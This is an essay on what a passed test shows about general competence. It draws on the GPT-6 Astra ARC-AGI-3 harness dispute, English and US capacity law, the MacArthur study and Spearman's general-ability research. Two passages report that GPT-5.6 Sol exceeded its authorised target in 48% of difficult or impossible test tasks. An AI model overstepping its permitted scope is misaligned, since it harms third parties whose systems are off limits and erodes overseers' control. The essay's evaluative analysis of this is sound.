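# What success on a narrow task shows about an AI system's general competence

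## The inference from a passed test to general competence

A test gives direct evidence about a few tasks, and people use it to draw conclusions about much more. A university uses an entrance exam to predict how an applicant will do over several years of study. A court may use an IQ score to judge whether a defendant has an intellectual disability. AI developers publish results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and readers conclude that a system can reason, do a certain job, or pose a danger. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has theories of when such conclusions hold for people, and courts and clinicians have their own rules. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to machines.

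A case from September 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties with inferring general competence from a passed test. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The same day, the company's president welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches people in every area.

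### What the test measured

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the test, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player sees the grid, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects, so general knowledge helps little. The Foundation keeps most of the games secret, and Astra's scores come from a set of 55 that outsiders cannot download. In March 2026 the best model on that set scored 0.5%.

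If a person finishes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for finishing in fewer moves than the person.

The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them solved it completely. The baseline for a level is the move count of roughly the middle player among those who finished it, so people who gave up have no effect on it. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game. A typical person would not solve them all. A forum user writing as momom2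 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their statistics to get the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, since the paper states the rule openly, but the objection matters for claims about "human level" performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's own logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A model with nearly full marks therefore roughly matches the people who succeeded and does far better than the average person who tried.

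### The dispute over the set-up

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each new picture of the grid and determines what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the Foundation published on launch day, reports results with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9%, for about $7,000 less, with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points to a row in the Foundation's table where Astra, with the adapter on and reasoning effort set to none, still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

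The argument had started in July over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Turning on two ordinary settings, which OpenAI also uses in its products, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Foundation had kept its harness simple because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of particular puzzles. Its paper describes one from Duke University that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings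 and the cost. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

Both scores seem legitimate, for different purposes. The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer gets, while the standard score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI ought to manage the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did only in part. The human parallel is an exam candidate who forgets her working after every line, but the comparison is limited because a person always brings her memory to an exam. With a model, someone has to decide whether memory counts as part of the model or part of the test setup.

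The most widely repeated comparison is unfair because it uses different harnesses for the two systems. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, but as Constantin points out, Sol's score comes from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the advance was real, but the headline comparison exaggerated it.

### Who concluded what

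Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. She does not report that he based this belief on ARC-AGI-3 in particular. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had already called the ARC result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), while denying that it proves AGI and saying that the key unknown is how robust the ability is. Chollet took a position in between. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress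 was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast of AGI closer.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike the world. When models still trailed people, ARC Prize published its human data in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* with the comment "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are consistent, though some readers may find it too convenient to treat the gap as proof that AGI is absent without treating the closing of the gap as proof that it has arrived. Failure at something any general learner could do is strong evidence against general ability, but success removes only one of the objections to a claim of general ability.

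The disagreement is also partly about what "AGI" means. The Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A puzzle score is much closer to the Foundation's definition, which concerns learning, than to OpenAI's, which concerns jobs.

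### Five claims

It helps to separate the things that someone might conclude from the Astra result:

1. It solved these games, on this occasion, with this set-up.
2. It can solve games of this kind.
3. It has a general ability to learn unfamiliar things.
4. People can rely on it at work.
5. It can answer for what it does.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and the evidence changes from one claim to the next. The claim that Astra solved these games is about as certain as such claims get, because the organisation that made the test also ran it.

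There is also decent support for the claim that the system can solve games of this kind, because the Foundation deliberately made the secret games unlike the public ones. However, a developer could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. OpenAI states in a footnote that its two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover the training data.

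A general ability to learn should also show up on other tests, but the September evidence from those was mixed. Pixel Magazine compared two independent rankings. Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, ranked Astra clearly first. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The most direct evidence that a system can do a job is how well it does that job. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is listed under professional tasks. That is the highest score in the row, but it is still less than half. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, spent a great deal of computing time on practical projects and concluded that Astra is a fully capable AI engineer. Latent Space was right to give Astra engineering jobs and to disclaim any expertise on the benchmarks. But when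 testers choose their own projects and report the highlights, their results are weak evidence of how often a system fails.

Puzzle scores are no evidence of whether a system can be held responsible for what it does. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model oversteps its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about the models' conduct, but it does not settle who is to blame when that conduct goes wrong.

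### Terms from the measurement of people

Psychometrics has terms for where these steps can fail. *Performance* is what a person or system did on a particular occasion, under particular conditions. *Competence* is the lasting ability that observers infer from the performance. A pianist with a fever may play badly without having become a worse pianist. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are two performances by one model, so anyone describing its competence at these games has to specify the conditions.

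*Reliability* is how consistent a test's scores are when it is repeated. If an applicant types 40 words a minute on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, the employer has learned little from either result. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores. A written driving test may rank learners in the same order every time and still be poor evidence of who can handle an icy road. Psychologists call an unobserved quality such as reasoning a *construct*, and the validity of interpreting scores as a measure of it *construct validity*. Hardly anyone doubts that Astra would do well on the same games again, and most of the argument about it concerns construct validity.

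A *true score* is the average a test-taker would get over many independent sittings of a test. A pupil who would average 70 has a true score of 70, even on a day she gets 76. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. If her marks typically land about four points from 70, her standard error is four points, and a 76 is not very unusual for her.

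ARC Prize gives only one score for each combination of harness and effort, so we can't calculate a standard error. The adapter results range from 96.7% to 99.9% over six levels of effort, with the top score at "high" effort and 98.6% at "maximum". That looks more like luck than harm from extra thinking. OpenAI's table reports the best result at any effort, and the best of several runs will tend to be above the true score. (The much-quoted finding that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels comes from the 98.6% run.) An error of about a point matters little here, though it can decide the result when a score is near a pass mark. Repeating the tests would not remove the 37-point gap between the two harnesses, because each set-up has its own true score.

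### What the conclusion is for

How much evidence a conclusion needs depends on how it will be used. An employer who hires someone on a misleading test result loses some wages and can end the contract. Where the law bars the execution of people with intellectual disability, a court that reads too much ability into a score may condemn someone the law protects, and an execution cannot be reversed. Doctors who assess consent to treatment can do harm with either kind of error. If they wrongly find that a patient lacks capacity, the legal status of being able to make a particular decision for oneself, she loses the right to refuse an operation. If they wrongly find that she has it, she may refuse an operation that would have saved her life while too confused to understand what she is refusing.

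When choosing safeguards against misuse, unlike when hiring, underrating a model is worse than overrating it. A developer that underrates a model's ability to break into computers exposes strangers to attack, while one that overrates it inconveniences customers and loses sales. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical" and limited the model's strongest abilities in that field to a small group of trusted testers. A single success might justify that restriction but be far too little evidence to justify giving the same model a job.

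Five views of what success on a narrow task shows have developed around these different uses. In the law and practice of medical consent, competence is specific to a decision, so showing it for one decision does not establish it for another. Many intelligence researchers hold that test scores reveal a general ability, which would make a high score on one test a reason to expect high scores on others. Validity theorists want separate evidence for every step from the score to the final claim. Some critics of AI benchmarks argue that tests made for humans mislead about machines, since a machine may reach the same answers by a method that fails elsewhere. In the assessment of dangerous capabilities, there is a case for assuming the worst after one success, because a model that has done something harmful once can presumably do it again.

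## The view that competence is specific to a decision

A woman with dementia may no longer understand her investments but still know exactly why she wants to keep living with her sister. A doctor who concludes from her trouble with money that she cannot make decisions takes away a choice she was able to make. To prevent this mistake, the legal test in England and Wales is whether a person can make a particular decision at the time she has to make it. A diagnosis, an IQ score or a failure with some other decision may be a reason to check whether she can, but it is not enough to show that she can't.

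In the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), Lord Stephens compared this functional approach with two others that law reformers had considered. Under the outcome approach, an assessor treats a choice that defies conventional wisdom as incompetent, so a patient could refuse surgery only when her doctor agreed that refusing was sensible. Under the status approach, the assessor goes by a category such as age or diagnosis. This is quick, and the law still uses it where a rough rule is enough, as when it bars everyone under 18 from voting, but it treats all members of the category alike. The functional approach protects a capable patient who has an alarming diagnosis, and it can also identify a patient who agrees to everything her doctor proposes without understanding it.

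The approach also needs very little theory. An assessor can judge whether a patient is competent to decide about an operation by hearing her explain the risks and weigh them against her own wishes. The assessor does not have to know whether intelligence is one thing or many, because the test uses nearly the same abilities as the decision.

### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her. An unwise decision is not enough on its own to show that she lacks capacity.

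Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, "at the material time", she cannot make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The impairment may be temporary. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that the definition does not concern "any theoretical ability to make decisions generally". A court therefore decides first whether the person is unable to make this decision, and then whether the impairment is the cause. It decides both on the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity must be more likely than not.

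Section 3 explains what being unable to decide means. The person must be able to do four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means

Failing at any one of them is enough, but the thresholds are low. The information can be conveyed through a simple explanation or a visual aid, and a patient who can retain it only briefly may still pass. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing.

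Because the test requires a person to use or weigh information, understanding it is not enough. A patient might correctly repeat that an untreated infection will kill her, yet give that fact no weight because she has a delusion that she cannot die. She could pass a quiz on the information but still cannot make the decision. However, the UK Supreme Court warned against demanding a more refined analysis from people with impairments than other people carry out in daily life.

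### How much depends on defining the matter

JB was a 38-year-old man with autism and brain damage from severe epilepsy, though his general intellectual functioning was too high for a diagnosis of learning disability. The lawyers on both sides agreed that he could not decide where to live, what care to receive or how to use the internet, but they disagreed about whether he could decide to have sex. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and contraception, and he knew that he could say no, but he did not understand that a woman who had agreed to sex could change her mind once it had started.

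The trial judge asked whether JB had capacity to *consent to* sexual relations. The other person's consent was not part of the relevant information for that question, and she declared that he had capacity. The Court of Appeal asked instead whether he had capacity to decide to *engage in* sexual relations, since he wanted to initiate them. The relevant information then had to include the fact that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout. The court made an interim declaration that there was reason to believe JB lacked capacity, and sent the final decision back to the judge. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the new wording. The provisional answer was reversed because two words in the question had changed, not because there was new evidence about JB's understanding.

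The case shows that even a decision-specific test requires a judge to generalise when deciding how wide "the matter" is. For JB, the matter was sex with any woman. Lord Stephens thought it would usually be impractical and intrusive to assess a person afresh for each possible partner. He allowed a narrower question in some cases, such as when one partner in a long-standing couple develops dementia. A person might learn to understand one partner's responses without ever being able to understand those of many hypothetical partners.

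Judges could get whatever answer they like by choosing how to define the decision, though the facts of the case limit that choice. JB wanted to approach women, so a question about accepting other people's proposals left out most of what he would be deciding. His lawyers also argued that the law on capacity exists only to protect the person concerned. The court disagreed, because the foreseeable consequences of a decision include harm to others.

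### Standing trial, pleading guilty and going without a lawyer

American courts use "competence" for the legal status that English lawyers call "capacity". In criminal cases it concerns the defendant's state of mind during the proceedings, not whether he was insane at the time of the crime. In three US Supreme Court cases, judges disagreed about how far a finding of competence for one purpose applies to others.

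Milton Dusky had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and according to the University of Virginia's summary of *Dusky v. United States*, an assessment had concluded that he could not properly understand the proceedings or help his lawyer. He was tried and convicted anyway, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1960. The justices held that a defendant must have "sufficient present ability to consult with his lawyer" with reasonable rational understanding, as well as a rational and factual understanding of the case against him. They refused to treat a narrower success, knowing the time and place and having some memory of events, as evidence of these more demanding abilities.

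*Godinez v. Moran* (1993) addressed whether someone who meets the *Dusky* standard may also plead guilty and give up his lawyer. According to FindLaw's text of the case, Richard Moran shot three people dead in Nevada and then tried to kill himself. Two psychiatrists found him competent to stand trial. Less than three months later, he asked to dismiss his lawyers and plead guilty so that nobody would present evidence in his favour at sentencing. He was taking four prescription drugs at the time, and the judge did not ask what they were. He received a death sentence.

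A federal appeals court thought that Moran's choices required a higher standard, a capacity for "reasoned choice". The Supreme Court held that the *Dusky* standard was enough. Justice Thomas reasoned that a defendant who goes to trial with a lawyer has to make comparable decisions, such as whether to testify. He added that the waiver of a right must also be knowing and voluntary, which requires that the defendant actually understand the choice, not just be able to. Justice Kennedy argued for a single standard on practical grounds. With two standards, judges could disagree about which one applied when a defendant changed his plea in the middle of a trial, and the difference between "rational understanding" and "reasoned choice" was hard to state.

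Justice Blackmun's dissent expressed the decision-specific view by saying that someone competent to play basketball is not thereby competent to play the violin. The psychiatrists had examined Moran's ability to work with a lawyer, so their findings were no longer relevant once he had none. The majority replied, in effect, that Moran had only to be competent to *give up* counsel, not to *do without* it. That distinction is sound as far as it goes, since a woman can make a good decision to paint her own house and then paint it badly. But Moran did have to appear alone at a hearing that decided whether he would live, so Blackmun seems to have described the matter better.

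In *Indiana v. Edwards* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court settled a question it had left open, holding that a state may refuse to let a mentally ill defendant represent himself even if he is competent to stand trial. Ahmad Edwards, who had schizophrenia, tried to steal shoes, fired at a security officer and wounded a bystander. Between 2000 and 2004 he went from incompetent to competent and back again, then recovered on medication. The trial judge found him competent to stand trial but refused his request to represent himself. Justice Breyer wrote that mental illness "is not a unitary concept". A defendant might be able to cooperate with a lawyer but still be unable to make motions, question witnesses and address a jury.

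Justice Scalia, in dissent, objected that the state had taken away a right in the name of fairness. Edwards wanted to argue self-defence, while his lawyer argued that he had not intended to kill. Edwards had also correctly explained how jury selection works. Scalia added that the trial judge never said precisely which abilities Edwards lacked. This complaint seems the most damaging to the decision-specific view, because the majority also declined to adopt Indiana's proposed standard, which was whether a defendant could communicate coherently with the court. A separate test for each task protects people only if someone states what the test is. Otherwise the judge has more discretion than under one crude standard, and the defendant has fewer grounds for appeal.

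### The MacArthur study

Breyer cited research on defendants that found understanding, reasoning and appreciation to be separable abilities. The best-known evidence on medical decisions comes from Grisso and Appelbaum's *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995). They tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease (the angina group) in three American cities. They matched each patient with a healthy community member of the same sex and race and of similar age, education and occupation.

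The researchers built three tests based on standards that courts apply. For understanding, they told participants about a disorder and its treatments and asked them to explain it back. For appreciation, they asked patients whether they accepted that they had the disorder and that treatment might help. For reasoning, participants chose a treatment for an imaginary patient and explained the choice, then worked through problems involving probabilities and comparisons. One item in this test recorded whether participants could state a choice at all, and about 95% could.

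Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any community group would fall below them. They counted only extreme scores for appreciation as impaired.

| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on every test taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 48.1% |
| Depression | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 76.1% |
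| Angina | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| Community | 2.4% | 2.0% | not tested | 96.0% |

(The angina row does not quite add up, since 7.3% and 2.4% cannot produce 12.2% with at least one impairment. The error is too small to affect the argument.)

The table strongly supports the rule against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia, most of them tested within days of admission, did adequately on every measure. The rest were impaired on at least one, so the diagnosis still gives a doctor good reason to look more closely. The true rate of impairment was probably higher than the table suggests, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

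The tests also picked out different people. In the schizophrenia group, 52% of patients were impaired on at least one of the three tests. That figure would have been 28% if all three had caught the same patients, and about 75% if there had been no overlap. The result was close to the 58% that three unrelated tests would produce. In the depression group there was almost no overlap. A second report on the same groups, *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, used a different cut-off and again found that each measure identified different patients. It also found that the legal standards had no consistent order of strictness, so passing a supposedly harder test did not guarantee passing an easier one.

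These results are often useful to defenders of the decision-specific view, but they support only part of it. Participants faced only decisions about treatment. The study shows that a person can have some of the abilities needed for a single decision and lack others. To show that competence varies from one decision to another, researchers would have to test the same people on several decisions.

When researchers presented the information again, one paragraph at a time, the average understanding score in the schizophrenia group rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10, though some patients still did badly. Some of the gain may have come from hearing the material a second time. Either way, a poor first answer was weak evidence of a lasting inability, which is the reasoning behind the English duty to help people before judging their capacity.

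Hospitals often fall back on the outcome approach in practice. Grisso and Appelbaum point out that clinicians tend to question a patient's competence when she refuses treatment. Only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse, far fewer than the share with impaired abilities, so most patients who cannot weigh a treatment have probably agreed to it.

### Shared abilities and general findings

Different decisions require many of the same abilities. Anyone choosing between two operations or two mortgages has to follow an explanation, remember it and compare consequences, and a person who cannot do these things in one setting will probably struggle in another. The MacArthur data partly support this. Verbal ability, which the researchers measured with parts of a standard intelligence test, correlated with reasoning in both psychiatric groups, and its correlation with understanding was clearest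 in the depression group. The strongest correlation was 0.46, so verbal ability accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. Among patients with schizophrenia, disorganised thinking was associated with poor understanding, and nothing suggests that disorganised thinking is limited to medical topics.

The instruction to infer nothing from one decision about another is therefore too strong as a statement about evidence. If a surgeon finds in the morning that a patient cannot follow a simple explanation, that gives a solicitor some reason to doubt that the patient can make a will that afternoon. The instruction makes better sense as a rule about proof, under which the solicitor should still check the patient's competence even though the surgeon has already done so. The best argument for keeping the rule comes from appreciation, the ability of patients to see that a diagnosis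 applies to them. Patients' scores on appreciation had no significant correlation with verbal ability or with the severity of their symptoms, so a doctor who relied on a general impression of sharpness would miss many of the patients who lacked it.

The other, practical difficulty is that a court cannot assess capacity separately for every decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a court can appoint a deputy to make decisions for someone who lacks capacity. A deputy who pays a man's rent, heating and groceries cannot go back to court for each bill, so the court has to make a finding about a whole class of decisions, including many that have not come up yet. This finding is a forecast, and it will sometimes be wrong about a decision the man could have made himself. It can also go out of date, as Edwards's changes between 2000 and 2004 show. The sensible compromise is to make the class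 as narrow as the deputy's job allows and to review the finding, which fits the Act's principle of considering less restrictive options. Such general findings are compatible with the functional approach, provided that the court bases them on the abilities the decisions require and not on the man's diagnosis.

### Authorising an AI system for one kind of decision

Capacity law was written for people, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The practice that carries over best is stating the matter in question before judging the evidence. Suppose a shop wants a model to deal with refunds. Success at "approve refunds under £50 when the courier's record shows that the parcel never arrived" is poor evidence of competence to "handle complaints", a much wider matter that includes recognising fraud, calming an angry customer and deciding when to call a manager.

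The lesson of JB applies with some force to security testing, where a company asks someone to break into its computers to find weaknesses. If the matter is "find a way in", a model that succeeds has passed, but the relevant information for "carry out a security test" includes the fact that other people's systems are off limits because their owners have not agreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might pass on the narrow definition but would clearly fail on the wider one, because it went beyond its authorised target in 48% of the company's difficult or impossible test tasks.

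The "material time" also has an equivalent. An authorisation would have to name the model version, the harness, the tools and the limits on the model's actions, and it would lapse when any of these changed substantially. The English duty to help applies less well to AI models. Helping a patient with pictures and simple words is fair because the aim is to let her decide if she possibly can, but a tester should give a model only the help it will have in use. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with preserved reasoning would not justify authorising it to work under a harness that discards the reasoning.

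Capacity law is mostly about whether a person can make a choice, whereas an employer wants to know whether a system can do the work. *Edwards* is therefore a closer comparison than *Godinez*, since it concerned whether a man could conduct a trial. Interviews can mislead even with people, as some patients interview well but cannot cope at home. They are a weaker test for software, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce a good explanation of almost any risk. The tester therefore has to watch whether the risk changes what the model does. Testers have a large advantage over doctors because they can put a model through the same decision thousands of times, with small variations, and count the failures.

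Authorising a general assistant one decision at a time raises the deputy's problem, because its owner does not know in advance what people will ask for. The owner will have to authorise classes of task instead. That requires some view of which tasks draw on the same abilities, which the functional approach does not provide.

The presumption of capacity is the part of the legal approach that does not transfer to AI systems. Denzil Lush, a judge who specialised in these cases, listed a better balance between autonomy and protection among the reasons for the 2005 Act. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* links the capacity to consent with autonomous decision-making and, through it, with a person's dignity and rights. The law tolerates the risk of a bad decision because people are deciding about their own lives. The UK Supreme Court adds that people can learn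 from their mistakes and become more independent. When a shop's model refuses a valid refund, the customer bears the loss, and letting the model decide did not protect anyone's control over their own life.

Even for people, the presumption of capacity covers only decisions about their own affairs. A surgeon may refuse an operation on herself without proving anything, but she needs years of training and a licence to operate on someone else. An AI system that acts for others is like a surgeon operating on a patient, so whoever wants to deploy it should have to show that it is competent. The autonomy that deserves respect here is the user's. An adult with capacity is entitled to let an unreliable model plan her own holiday, even though that is unwise.

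The presumption also has a statistical justification. In the community group, 96% did adequately, which suggests that most adults can make most ordinary decisions, so assessing everybody would waste effort and insult people for little gain. A long record of success on a class of tasks, under the same conditions, could justify a similar presumption about a model. That presumption would rest on evidence, not on any right of the system, and could be withdrawn after a few bad failures.

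## The view that test scores reveal a general ability

Many intelligence researchers think that, in people, almost all mental tasks draw on one general ability. If they are right, doing well at any demanding task is some evidence of being good at the rest.

The idea comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 paper *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a preparatory school, he recorded the boys' class ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, obtained a ranking of their musical talent, and tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of these six measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures agree perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

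All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 for music and pitch to 0.83 for classics and French. Psychologists now call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and they call the single statistical dimension that summarises it the *general factor*, or *g*. Surprisingly, a boy's musical talent was more closely related to his mathematics (0.51) than to his ear for pitch, which is hard to explain if musicians simply have a special gift for hearing tones. Spearman estimated that pitch correlated with general intelligence at 0.94 and music at 0.70. If general intelligence were the only thing connecting pitch and music, they should correlate at 0.94 × 0.70, or 0.66. After correcting for measurement error, he found a correlation of 0.63.

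Such a close match is probably partly luck, since the main result from this school came from only 22 boys. Spearman also claimed too much when he concluded from tests at a village school that the general element in hearing, sight and touch was identical to general intelligence. He based this on a correlation of about 1 after correction, but the observed correlation was 0.38. The correction depended on the correlation among the three sensory tests, which was only 0.25. Had that figure been 0.35, which is quite possible with 24 children, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

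He did find some abilities that *g* could not account for. Two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than with two French ones, and he attributed about a quarter of what each pair shared to something specific to the language. Five tests of one kind are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than five tests of different kinds.

Spearman makes the boldest version of the claim in *The Abilities of Man* (1927), where he calls it the "indifference of the indicator". To measure *g*, he writes, "any test will do just as well as any other", however silly it looks, provided that it correlates equally well with *g*. Tests differ a lot in this respect. In one set of results he cites, naming opposites correlated with *g* at 0.71, but telling apart the speeds of a metronome correlated at only 0.32. By this reasoning, the toy-like look of ARC-AGI-3's games is no objection to it, but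 someone has to show that success at them goes with success at other tasks.

### The one-factor model

The simplest mathematical version of the theory divides a test score into three parts:

score = loading × *g* + specific part + error

The *loading* is the correlation between the test and *g*. The specific part is any ability that this test requires and other tests do not, and the error is the effect of things like luck and tiredness. Scores are measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average, which is set at zero. If two tests share nothing except *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Spearman made this calculation for music and pitch.

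Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.71 on general ability, so that they correlate at 0.5. The best prediction of how far someone will score from the average on the second test, in standard deviations, is their distance from the average on the first times the correlation. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first should therefore score about one above average on the second. On the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone who scores 130 on the first test should score about 115 on the second.

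The prediction is only an average, and scores spread around it by √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87 standard deviations, almost as much as they do among people in general. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who get 130 on the first test will get between 102 and 128 on the second. About 12% will reach 130 again, compared with 2% of the whole population, and another 12% will be below average. An excellent result on the first test makes one on the second about five times as likely, though still unlikely.

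More tests improve the prediction because the errors and the parts of the scores specific to each test tend to cancel out. The table shows the expected score on a new test for someone who has scored two standard deviations above average on every test so far, if all the tests correlate at 0.5.

| Tests taken | Expected score on a new test | Spread around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.76 |
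| 10 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tests. The spread never falls below 0.71, because the score on the new test also depends on factors specific to that test and on error. Even if we knew someone's general ability perfectly, we would still be quite unsure how she would do on any particular task.

### Predicting job performance

Ability is also only part of what makes people succeed. Spearman and a colleague compared test scores with academic results for about a thousand students at University College London. Hardly anyone who did badly on the tests did very well in their studies, but many students did well on the tests and badly in their studies. The largest group of these underachievers were able to do the work, as their scores showed, but preferred games or parties.

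In hiring research, a test's "validity" is the correlation between its scores and later job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the validity of general ability tests at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, based on a study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The figure was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled jobs, as one would expect if general ability (*g*) matters more in more complex work.

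Nobody observed a correlation of 0.51. The researchers had adjusted the raw figure upwards, partly because performance ratings are unreliable and partly because of *range restriction*. When an employer hires only high scorers, the people left to study differ less from one another, and the correlation shrinks. Spearman had met this problem in 1904, when he tried to explain why tests at Columbia University barely correlated with students' marks. He argued that a university had already selected its students for ability. (He also blamed the procedure, which crammed 22 tests into 45 minutes while the examiner noted the shape of the student's nose.)

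Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that the usual adjustment for range restriction was often far too large. Researchers can calculate the adjustment only if they know how widely scores varied among all the applicants, which requires testing people when they apply. Most studies instead tested existing employees, whom the company had hired in some other way, such as by interview. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself reduces the spread of scores to 60% of the original, which requires an adjustment of 67%. But hiring on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less usually leaves at least 90% of the spread, so the adjustment should generally be under 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to both kinds of study.

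Sackett, Zhang and colleagues report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80% of the studies tested existing employees. Their revised estimate for general ability is 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and gets 0.22.

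If the correlation is 0.51, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above average on the test has a predicted job performance about one standard deviation above average, as with the second test in the example. The prediction falls to 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.31, and to 0.4 at 0.22. The test still has some value to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because small advantages add up, but it is a poor basis for confidence about any one hire.

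*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions. A reasonable objection to the revision is that missing information about applicants does not prove that range restriction was small, since an employer may have selected applicants by a method very similar to the test. Still, the revision seems mostly right, because researchers have to justify an adjustment that suits one kind of study before applying it to another. Even if every study's result needed raising by 10%, the overall estimate would rise only from 0.31 to about 0.34.

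The revision also changes how general ability compares with more specific evidence. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now have the highest validity, at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge have a validity of 0.40, and work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, 0.33. This gives some support to the decision-specific view, because most of the best predictors resemble the job. General ability tests still have an important advantage because employers can use them on people who have never done the job and know nothing about it.

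### Why the tests correlate

Several explanations fit the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, so the correlations alone can't establish the cause. The most natural explanation is that one property of the brain, such as its speed or efficiency, affects performance on every task. But Spearman himself left room for several causes when he wrote in 1904 of a common function "or group of functions".

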